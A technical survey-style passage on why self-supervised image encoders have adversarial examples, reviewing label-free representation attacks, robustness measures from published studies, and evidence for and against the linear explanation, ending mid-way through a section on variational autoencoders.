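# Why self-supervised encoders and other models without class labels have adversarial examples

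## What an adversarial example is when the model assigns no class

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model's output change a great deal. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "car" or "dog". A change too faint for a person to notice can make the network return a different label, often with high confidence. In terms of classes, the network divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and the change moves the picture across a border between regions.

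Many widely used networks assign no labels. An *encoder* maps an input to a vector, its *representation*, which other programs use for tasks such as finding similar pictures or marking out the objects in a street scene. Encoders can learn from unlabelled data, and they have adversarial examples too. A small, well-chosen change to the input moves its representation far away. Some researchers attribute this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks whose inputs have many dimensions, or to what training leaves unconstrained between one example and the next. Others attribute it to fragile but useful patterns in the data, to the way one common training method spreads representations apart, or to features that share too few dimensions. Most of these ideas began as explanations of classifiers, and it is not obvious how much of each applies to models without labels.

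### The classifier case

The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel of $x+r$ still between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of two things, the size of $r$ and the network's loss on the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. This worked on every image they tried and for every network they studied. One of those networks was AlexNet, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They altered a set of pictures so that AlexNet labelled every one of them an ostrich. The average distortion, over 64 examples, was about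 0.0065.

A much cheaper method followed a year later from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step. Compute the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels, then move every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

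Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The *perturbation budget* $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attack may make under a stated norm, in this case the maximum norm $\ell_\infty$, which limits the change to each pixel separately. One such step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

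The standard attack today, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), repeats the step many times at a smaller size. After each step, it moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. Both methods need the label $y$ to compute the classification loss they raise, so without a label the attacker needs another objective.

### Encoders and how they learn without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task built from unlabelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods for images into broad families by task.

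In *contrastive learning* the network learns to recognise two altered copies of one image as a pair. SimCLR, a well-known example, makes two views of each picture by random cropping, colour shifts and blurring, and encodes both. For a pair of views $i$ and $j$ of the same picture, a typical loss of this family is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of view $i$, $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The numerator pulls the two views together. The sum in the denominator runs over the other images as well, and it pushes them away. MoCo works on the same principle but keeps a queue of earlier images to push against.

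*Self-distillation* does not use the pushing step. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different views of one picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The copies could match without learning anything useful by outputting the same constant vector for every picture. BYOL avoids this by giving the student a small additional network and making the teacher's weights a slow running average of the student's. SimSiam later showed that the running average is unnecessary as long as no gradient flows through one of the two branches. DINO is also a self-distillation method. Other methods prevent the constant solution by requiring the dimensions of the representation to vary and to carry different information. The boundaries between these groups are loose, and *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), a paper on attacking encoders, puts clustering methods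 in a separate group.

*Masked image modelling* hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. The masked autoencoder (MAE) predicts the missing pixels using a second network, the decoder, which users discard after training. DINOv2, one of the most widely used off-the-shelf encoders, combines self-distillation with masking and predicts the representations of the hidden patches instead of their pixels.

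Diffusion models learn a related task, which is to remove noise that has been added to images in graded amounts. People mostly use these models to generate images, but their internal activations can also serve as a representation. Each of these families of objectives is a *training paradigm*, as is ordinary supervised training.

The *autoencoder* is older than all of these. Its encoder compresses the input into a vector, its decoder rebuilds the input from that vector, and training reduces the difference between the input and the reconstruction. Balestriero and colleagues treat it as a forerunner of self-supervised learning. They write that researchers found the representations transferred better to other tasks when the network had to restore a missing part of its input.

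Researchers usually test a representation with a *linear probe*. They freeze the encoder, train one linear layer on its outputs with labelled data, and measure the accuracy. For ImageNet, the layer maps the encoder's outputs to scores for 1,000 classes, as *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes. The same method works for tasks other than classification. *DINOv3* (2025) puts a linear layer on the output for each patch to label the regions of a picture or to estimate depth.

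An encoder with a probe on top is a classifier and can be attacked as one. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 with a network of about a billion parameters that had learned without labels from some ten million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on the network's last layer, without changing that layer, and found imperceptible image changes that made the detector miss cars. They also attacked a small autoencoder with a classifier on top, using handwritten digits. The attack fooled it completely, but required an average distortion of 0.086, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary networks of similar accuracy. Both attacks still relied on a label, even though the features came from unlabelled data.

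### Attacks that use no labels

A *representation attack* does without the probe. Let $f$ now be an encoder and $d$ a measure of distance between representations. The untargeted attack looks for the permitted change that moves the representation furthest,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

and the targeted attack picks some other input $x_t$ and tries to land on its representation,

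$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big).$$

PGD carries over almost unchanged. In the version of Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, the untargeted step is

$$\hat{x}_{u+1} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(\hat{x}_u + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_u} d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x))\big)\Big).$$

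The step size is $\alpha$, the projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ returns the image to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and clipping keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. A targeted attack replaces $f(x)$ with $f(x_t)$ and subtracts the step.

The untargeted attack has one peculiarity. It cannot start from the original image. Take $d$ to be the squared Euclidean distance. Its gradient with respect to $\delta$ is

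$$2\,J(x+\delta)^{\top}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big),$$

where $J$ is the *encoder Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the input. At $\delta=0$ the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero and the first step goes nowhere. The original image sits at the bottom of a bowl, where the ground is flat even though every way out leads up or at least not down. A random nudge solves the problem. Petrov and Kwiatkowska start PGD from a random point within the budget, and for the one-step attack they add a small perturbation before taking the gradient. A targeted attack does not strictly need this, because $f(x)$ and $f(x_t)$ differ from the outset.

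The choice of $d$ matters a little. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) lower the cosine similarity between the old and new representations. They first subtract the average representation over a set of training images, because some encoders place all their outputs well away from the origin, which makes the cosine uninformative. Their pseudocode starts from the unaltered image, where the gradient of the cosine is also zero. In exact arithmetic the attack would stay there, so presumably rounding error moves it away.

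### Giving one image the representation of another

The targeted attack goes back to Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They chose a source image, a guide image of a different class, and a layer of a trained network, then searched for a picture that looks like the source but has the guide's representation at that layer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a later review, gives a formula for this search that amounts to the targeted objective above, with $x$ as the source, $x_t$ as the guide, $f$ as the network up to the chosen layer and $d$ as the squared Euclidean distance. Sabour and colleagues write the budget as $\delta$ and mostly set it to 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which leaves almost no visible distortion.

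The main experiments used Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, and its layer FC7, a vector of 4,096 numbers just below the class scores. The optimisation used no labels. When Caffenet then classified the resulting images for 100 random pairs, it never gave the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Other networks, some of which recognised scenes instead of objects, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

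A representation can cross into the guide's class without coming near the guide, so the label alone doesn't show how close the two are. At $\delta=10$, the altered images' distance to the guide at FC7 fell on average to about 12% of its original value, and at $\delta=5$ it fell to about 32%. Only 8% of the altered images remained closer to their own source than two typical images of the source's class are to each other.

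Sabour and colleagues found that the attack moves an image's representation into a region where natural images also lie. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the representations of natural images near each guide, and the altered image was an inlier, explained as well by the distribution as the natural images nearby. A second test, which compared the directions from each point to its neighbours, gave the same result. Images altered in the older way, to force a wrong label, lay apart from the natural images closest to them. A representation attack would therefore have been hard to detect from the FC7 vector alone.

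Every network in this experiment was trained with object or scene labels. The results therefore show that one can attack a representation directly, without using labels, but they leave open whether an encoder trained without labels would be as easy to attack. The method also failed in some cases. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, it needed a budget so large that traces of the guide were visible. On a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search at FC7 often stopped well short of the guide. The same paper also tests the cause of these adversarial examples, and those tests bear on the linear explanation.

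### Measuring the damage without labels

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes the label. An attack on an encoder moves a representation by some distance, and it is hard to say whether that distance is large, because encoders work on different scales and a single encoder may place some kinds of image close together and others far apart. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore judge the distance by comparison with other images. They assume that if people cannot tell an altered image from the original, its representation should be closer to the original's than to that of any other image, however similar. Three of their measures are based on this assumption.

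The *breakaway risk* concerns the untargeted attack. Draw two images $x$ and $x'$ at random and let $\hat{x}$ be the worst permitted alteration of $x$. The risk is the probability that $\hat{x}$ ends up closer to the stranger than to its own original:

$$\Pr\big(d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\big).$$

The *overlap risk* concerns the targeted attack. Push $x$ towards $x'$ to get $x^{\to x'}$, and push $x'$ towards $x$ to get $x'^{\to x}$. The two images overlap if the impostor lands closer to $f(x)$ than the altered version of $x$ itself:

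$$\Pr\big(d(f(x), f(x'^{\to x})) < d(f(x), f(x^{\to x'}))\big).$$

*Nearest-neighbour accuracy* is the share of images that, after an untargeted attack, are still closer to their own original than to any other unaltered image in the collection.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated all three on PASS, a set of photographs without people, with a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale. They tested six self-supervised encoders built on the standard convolutional network ResNet50, as well as the next-to-last layer of an ordinary supervised ResNet50. An appendix adds two transformers, MAE and MoCo v3. These were the standard models, without *adversarial training* (training on inputs that an attack has perturbed).

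They also ran a more practical test, the impersonation attack. The attacker has the public encoder but no access to the classifier built on it. The attacker alters a picture of a cat until its representation approaches that of a dog, or the reverse. They then count how often a linear probe classifies the altered picture as the wrong animal.

| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Overlap risk | Impersonation success, 50 steps |
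|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (supervised) | 0.120% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 0.0% | 39.6% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 0.1% | 34.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR v2 | 0.039% | 0.1% | 45.6% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 0.0% | 40.7% | 80.6% |
| MoCo, non-semantic negatives | 0.211% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.254% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| MAE (transformer) | 0.238% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 83.9% |
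| MoCo v3 (transformer) | 0.230% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 90.2% |

Nearest-neighbour accuracy is practically zero for every encoder, so an image search using any of them would almost never match an attacked picture with its original. The breakaway risks are small but consistent with this. In a collection of a million images, SimCLR's 0.039% means that, on average, about 390 other images lie closer to the attacked picture than the original does.

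No encoder is best on every measure. Among those built on ResNet50, whose overlap risks run from 34% to 93%, AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk. It also has the highest breakaway risk and the highest impersonation rate in the table. MoCo v2 does badly on overlap and best on impersonation. (The appendix credits MAE with the lowest breakaway risk of all the standard models, but its own figures give that place to SimCLR.)

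The wide spread in overlap risk is probably due in large part to the shortness of the attack. For this measure Petrov and Kwiatkowska used ten steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel only 0.01 from its random starting point, a fifth of the budget. By the triangle inequality, the two attacks must overlap if each closes more than half the distance between the images. After ten steps, the median attack still had 70% of the distance to go on AMDIM and 52% on MoCo v2. After fifty steps, the figures were 44% and 21%, and every other encoder in the table was also below 50%. Most pairs would therefore likely overlap for all nine encoders under the longer attack. AMDIM does resist a short attack better than MoCo v2, but the difference is in how quickly the attack succeeds.

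### What an explanation has to account for

Encoders that are otherwise reliable can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Pulfer and colleagues trained a classifier on the frozen outputs of a small DINOv2 encoder, and it classified 96.3% of test images correctly. Accuracy was 95.8% under heavy JPEG compression, 94.5% under strong blurring, and 88.5% after a quarter turn. A label-free attack on the encoder's patch outputs reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The allowed change works out to about 2.5 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel.

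So the damage cannot come from the size of the change. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made the digits hardly legible, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Changes in a few directions in the space of pictures therefore do far more damage than changes in almost any other direction, even at a sixteenth of the size. Explaining adversarial examples requires explaining where those few directions come from.

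The perturbations also don't look like anything recognizable. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska altered images of cats so that the standard encoders represented them as dogs, the changes looked like noise, with no visible muzzle or ear. Sabour and colleagues found no trace of the guide image in their altered images and little structure in the differences. The perturbations are also fragile. Pulfer and colleagues note that resizing or flipping an attacked image weakens their attack.

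Yet changes computed for one network can also fool another, so they are not merely accidents of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Changes computed for one of them, scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, gave the other an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. In the experiments of Sabour and colleagues, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made to fool one network, though they seldom assigned the guide's label. Pulfer and colleagues tried attacks across 18 self-supervised encoders and found that transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern, though it was somewhat more likely between encoders of different sizes from the same training method. An explanation of adversarial examples therefore has to account for transfer between some models but not others.

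Finally, the damage occurs before any class is assigned. An attack that Pulfer and colleagues aimed at segmentation, the task of labelling each region of a picture, left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Their label-free attack on the same DINOv2 encoder ruined both tasks, with segmentation falling from 81.4 to 11.6 on a scale of 100. It also cut the image search score on the easiest queries from 82.1 to 0.6. Image search compares representations directly and has no classes, so a theory that relies on borders between classes cannot explain the drop in search scores.

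## Linear behaviour in high dimensions

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because networks are too irregular. They compared adversarial inputs to the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear. Their argument was about classifiers but does not depend on boundaries between classes, so it is a natural first explanation to consider for encoders.

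### The worst change to one linear unit

A linear unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. With an image $x$ and weights $w$, the output is $w^\top x$, and a change $\delta$ to the image shifts it by $w^\top \delta$. Suppose that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The attacker does best by raising every value that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every value that has a negative weight by the same amount:

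$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. Random noise has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by $\varepsilon$, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. This equals $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when all the weights have the same size.

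A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values. Take weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one grey level in an 8-bit image. The worst-case change shifts the output by about 5.9, which is $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times the typical shift of about 0.015 from noise of the same size with random signs. So even a single linear unit is far more sensitive in one direction than in almost any other. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", because the unit responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger signals.

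Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The most common one, the ReLU, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative values to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that this leaves networks linear enough for the argument to apply. Their main evidence was the success of the one-step attack, which is exact for a linear model with two classes. On handwritten digits, with a large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, it produced an error rate of 99.9% in a plain linear classifier and 89.4% in a deep network. When they moved an image along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets.

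Two further results fit the argument. Training the deep network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error under attack at 86% to 90%. Training on adversarial digits reduced it to 17.9%. A network of radial basis functions, units that respond only near a stored centre, had an error rate of 55.4% under attack, but its average confidence in its mistakes was just 1.2%.

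### From one output to a whole representation

For an encoder $f$, the same reasoning starts from the first-order approximation

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J(x)$ is the encoder Jacobian. Each row of $J$ belongs to one coordinate of the representation and plays the part of $w$, so the largest possible shift in coordinate $i$ is $\varepsilon \sum_j |J_{ij}|$.

To treat the representation as a whole, it is easier to limit the Euclidean length $\eta$ of the change. The largest shift is then $\eta\sigma_1$, along the leading singular direction, where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $J$. A change in a random direction typically produces a shift of $\eta\|J\|_F/\sqrt{n}$, where $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$. If all of the encoder's sensitivity lies in one direction, the ratio of the largest shift to the typical one is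 again $\sqrt{n}$. If it is spread evenly over $r$ directions, the ratio is $\sqrt{n/r}$. Any linear map from an image of 150,528 values to 384 outputs has at most 384 such directions, so its largest shift is at least about 20 times the typical shift from random noise of the same length.

The targeted attack becomes a system of linear equations, $J\delta = f(x_t) - f(x)$, with 384 equations and 150,528 unknowns. If the rows of $J$ are linearly independent, the system has infinitely many solutions. Whether any of them fits the perturbation budget depends on how strongly $J$ responds in the required directions.

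The linear argument uses no labels, because $J$ depends only on the encoder. It gives the size of the shift, but not whether the shift is large enough to matter. In a classifier, a shift matters once it exceeds the gap between the highest class score and the next. An encoder has no such gap, so one can judge whether a shift of 5.9 is large only by comparing it with the distances between ordinary pictures, as Petrov and Kwiatkowska do.

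Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that attacks transfer because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that harms one is likely to harm another. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks rarely transferred among 18 encoders trained with different methods. This is at least compatible with the explanation, since those encoders do not share a task.

Goodfellow and colleagues state in their introduction that pretraining does not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples, but they report no experiment on it. Their closest test is of a generative model, the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which learns the distribution of the digits as well as how to classify them. The one-step attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5%, so learning to model the inputs is not enough for robustness. The result is weak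 evidence about encoders trained without labels, because this model infers the digit's class itself, without a separate classifier on top, and so must have learned from labels too. Goodfellow and colleagues left open whether some other form of generative training would help.

### Does the ordinary output grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument ignores the growth of the output $w^\top x$. The shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the output if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. A change of about 0.16 per pixel was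 needed to fool each of them on 99% of the digits, although the larger images had over fifty times as many pixels.

Whether the objection holds in general depends on how the terms of $w^\top x$ add up. In the earlier example with weights of size 0.01, assuming pixel values around 0.5, the output is about 750 if every weight is positive, so a shift of 5.9 is negligible. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, as in a network with random weights, the terms mostly cancel. The output is then typically about 2, and the shift is three times the output. Enlarging a digit is like the first case, because interpolation mostly copies existing pixels and every part of the sum grows in proportion.

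Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on them learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving a black-sided image along the gradient turns its right half gray and then white, and by the time the classifier changes its label, a person would too. Linearity in 10,000 dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the weights also have to respond to something that people do not see or do not use to judge the class.

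Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is *boundary tilting*. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier can tilt its boundary along such a direction with almost no effect on its accuracy, and the boundary then passes very close to the images. In one of their examples, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along the tilting direction than across it, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. They measure the strength of the resulting adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's boundary and the one midway between the average images of the two classes.

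As in the boundary-tilting argument, if images hardly vary in some direction, an encoder can respond steeply along it with little effect on its output for ordinary images. The rest of that argument does not apply directly, because an encoder has no boundary to tilt and no class averages to measure the tilt against. A linear probe would add both, but representation attacks work without one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

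The best theoretical support for the linear explanation comes from networks with random weights, before any training on data or labels. Standard initialisation scales the weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, to keep the size of the outputs steady. The worst-case shift $\varepsilon m n$ then grows with $\sqrt{n}$ while the ordinary output does not, which answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for this case. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the sum of absolute gradients grows at this rate in many standard architectures at initialisation.

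Several later proofs show that the attacks succeed. For a linear function, a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that random networks of fixed depth are close enough to linear, over a large enough region around the input, for this to work. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), which covers random networks whose layers get narrower with depth, shows that the step is only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the length of the input, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For the image above, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 1/388. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one fixed direction works across inputs in two-layer ReLU networks. *Adversarial Examples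 in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the approach beyond ReLU.

These theorems concern the sign of a single output, and flipping one sign does not necessarily move a whole representation far. Sabour and colleagues tested the harder case of moving a whole representation by repeating their attack with source and guide images on Caffenet with random weights. They tried both ordinary random weights and random weights made orthogonal to remove the overlaps between them. The table gives the remaining distance to the guide at layer FC7 as a share of the original distance.

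| Budget (out of 255) | Trained | Random, orthogonal | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 34% | 52% |
| 10 | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| 15 | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The untrained network is as easy to attack as the trained one when its weights are orthogonal. With ordinary random weights, it is slightly harder to attack when the perturbation limit is small, but no harder at the largest limit. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the structure of the network may be a significant factor. If so, neither labels nor training of any kind is necessary for adversarial examples.

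The comparison is weakened because each percentage is relative to the distance between two images in that particular network. An untrained network hasn't been trained to place a car far from a dog, so moving from one to the other may be easier there than in a trained network. The experiment shows that vulnerability doesn't require training, but not whether trained and untrained networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

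### How far the linear approximation reaches

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether trained classifiers are linear between an image and its one-step adversarial version. A ReLU network consists of exactly linear pieces, and their method finds every point at which a given line crosses from one piece to the next. If the network were linear between the two images, the line joining them would stay within one piece. It crossed many, and more per unit of length than a line in a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36 for handwritten digits and 1.78 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For the middle half of the digits the ratio ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the digits the adversarial line had no more crossings per unit of length than the random one.

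Many pieces would be compatible with the linear explanation if they all had nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average difference of over 250%. They consider the assumption behind the linear explanation falsified. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) defends approximate linearity with plots in which the class border runs nearly straight past many CIFAR-10 images. But a border can be straight while the scores on either side of it curve, so the plots do not contradict the measurement.

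Sabour and colleagues also ran the first test of the linear explanation on representations. They replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, solved for the best perturbation under the usual budget, and fed the result to the real network. The distance between the image's representation and the guide's never fell below 80% of its original value. The full attack reduced it to 50% or less at FC7 and at most of the layers below it. A single linear map that holds across the whole budget therefore cannot explain these examples. However, the goal was demanding, because bringing a representation near one particular point requires far more accuracy than moving it a long way in any direction.

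All of these networks had learned from labels. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of measurement on the self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2 (a convolutional network trained to fill in masked images). They compared these with three supervised networks and with CLIP and SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they increased the size of a perturbation until the real movement of the representation departed from the predicted movement $J\delta$. They counted a departure when the squared length was off by more than about 10%, or when the cosine of the angle between the two movements fell below 0.9. The table gives the median perturbation size at departure, as the root-mean-square change per pixel value in gray levels.

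| Encoder | Training | Random directions | Leading singular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (small) | self-supervised | 0.31 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | self-supervised | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 0.15 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt | supervised | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| ViT (small) | supervised | 0.16 | 0.007 or less |
| CLIP | images and text | 0.05 | 0.007 or less |
| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |

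In every encoder, the linear approximation typically fails before the change reaches one gray level. By comparison, Petrov and Kwiatkowska allowed almost thirteen gray levels per pixel, and Pulfer and colleagues used about two and a half to attack DINOv2. DINOv2 stays linear about twice as far as the supervised transformer of similar size, but this difference is small compared with the gap between any encoder's linear range and the changes that real attacks allow.

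The linear approximation fails worst along the leading singular direction, where the linear explanation most depends on it. The Jacobian predicts that a perturbation in this direction will move the representation 130 to 220 times as far as random noise of the same size. That is well above the minimum of 20 for an encoder with 384 outputs, and implies that most of the sensitivity lies in a handful of directions. But at about one gray level, the perturbation moved DINOv2's representation only 18% as far as predicted, and CLIP's only about 2%. Random noise moved the representations further than predicted, up to 2.8 times as far for CLIP. At this size, the leading direction is therefore probably still many times more harmful than noise for DINOv2, but may be hardly more harmful for CLIP.

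Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured networks before training, and the results limit what one can conclude from the proofs about random weights. An untrained ConvNeXt followed its linear approximation for perturbations up to 13.2 gray levels and an untrained transformer up to 6.9, which covers many perturbation sizes used in practice. After supervised training, these limits fell to 0.12 and 0.16. ResNet-50 started at 0.26 and ended at 0.15. In two of the three designs, training therefore removes most of the linearity the proofs depend on, yet the networks remain vulnerable.

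### Are robust networks less linear?

Most measurements find that networks that resist attacks are more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity were the flaw. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces along lines in the direction of an attack. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks had 3.4 times as many pieces as networks trained with DiffAI, a robust training method, and 1.5 times as many as networks trained adversarially with PGD. On handwritten digits, however, the PGD-trained networks had slightly more pieces than the ordinary ones.

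*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures the *local linearity error* of ImageNet classifiers. Two copies of an image are randomly perturbed, and the error is the difference between the loss at a point on the line between them and a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Over 10,000 images, the error was about a hundred times smaller in robust networks than in an ordinary one. However, a network that responds less to everything will also have a smaller error, even if its response is just as curved in proportion.

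The measurements by Szymkowiak and colleagues do not have this problem, because they compare the real movement with the predicted one. In versions of ResNet-50 that had adversarial training with increasing Euclidean budgets, the approximation held over about the same distance as in the ordinary network, 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels. But the network became much less steep. Over the same range of budgets, the predicted squared movement fell by a factor of about 1,700, which means its length fell by a factor of about 41. Training with limits on each pixel did extend the linear range by a factor of two or three, up to a budget of four gray levels, but the range still ended below one gray level. Adversarial training seems to work mainly by making the network less steep. This supports one part of the original argument, that a great many small sensitivities add up to a large one, and *First-order Adversarial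 Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* likewise found that vulnerability closely tracks the average size of the gradients. The measurements do not support the idea that networks would be safer if they were less linear.

### Following a gradient that turns

Gradient attacks can work well even if the gradient is accurate only over a fraction of a gray level, as DeepFool shows. This attack treats a classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest class border predicted by that approximation, and repeats from the new point if the label has not changed. If the classifier were linear, the first step would always succeed. Across four supervised ImageNet classifiers, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. But the median number of steps was no more than four, even where the first step was over ten times longer than the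 linear range. The gradient pointed in a useful direction, and recalculating it a few times made up for its errors.

The same can be put exactly for an encoder. The total movement of the representation is the sum of the small movements along the way:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

The linear approximation replaces every Jacobian on the path with the one at the start. Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked the representations of DINOv2 and three supervised encoders as the input moved along random lines. The mean squared speed of the representation rose to between 2.3 and 6.3 times its starting value and was still above that starting value at 66 gray levels. But by about one gray level, the representation's movement had largely turned away from its initial direction, so later movements no longer added to earlier ones.

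This suggests how PGD can succeed where the single linear approximation of Sabour and colleagues stalled. The encoder remains steep away from the original image, but the steep directions change, and an attacker who recalculates the gradient at each small step can follow them. This is not yet established for encoders without labels, because the measurements on DINOv2 followed random lines and singular directions instead of the path of a real attack. Such an attack needs no label, and it needs the encoder to be roughly linear only over each very short step. It also needs the encoder to be steep relative to the distances between the embeddings of ordinary images, and linearity does not explain why training would leave it that way.

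## Autoencoders: encoders left unconstrained between training points

Research on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which learns without labels, suggests that training leaves encoders steep because the objective constrains the encoder at the training images and barely constrains it anywhere else. The VAE's objective is explicit enough that researchers can work out which parts of the encoder it affects.

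### The variational autoencoder

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE has an encoder that maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution over vectors. This is nearly always a Gaussian with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a separate standard deviation $\sigma_k(x)$ for each coordinate $k$. To encode an image, the model draws a random vector

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x) \circ \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

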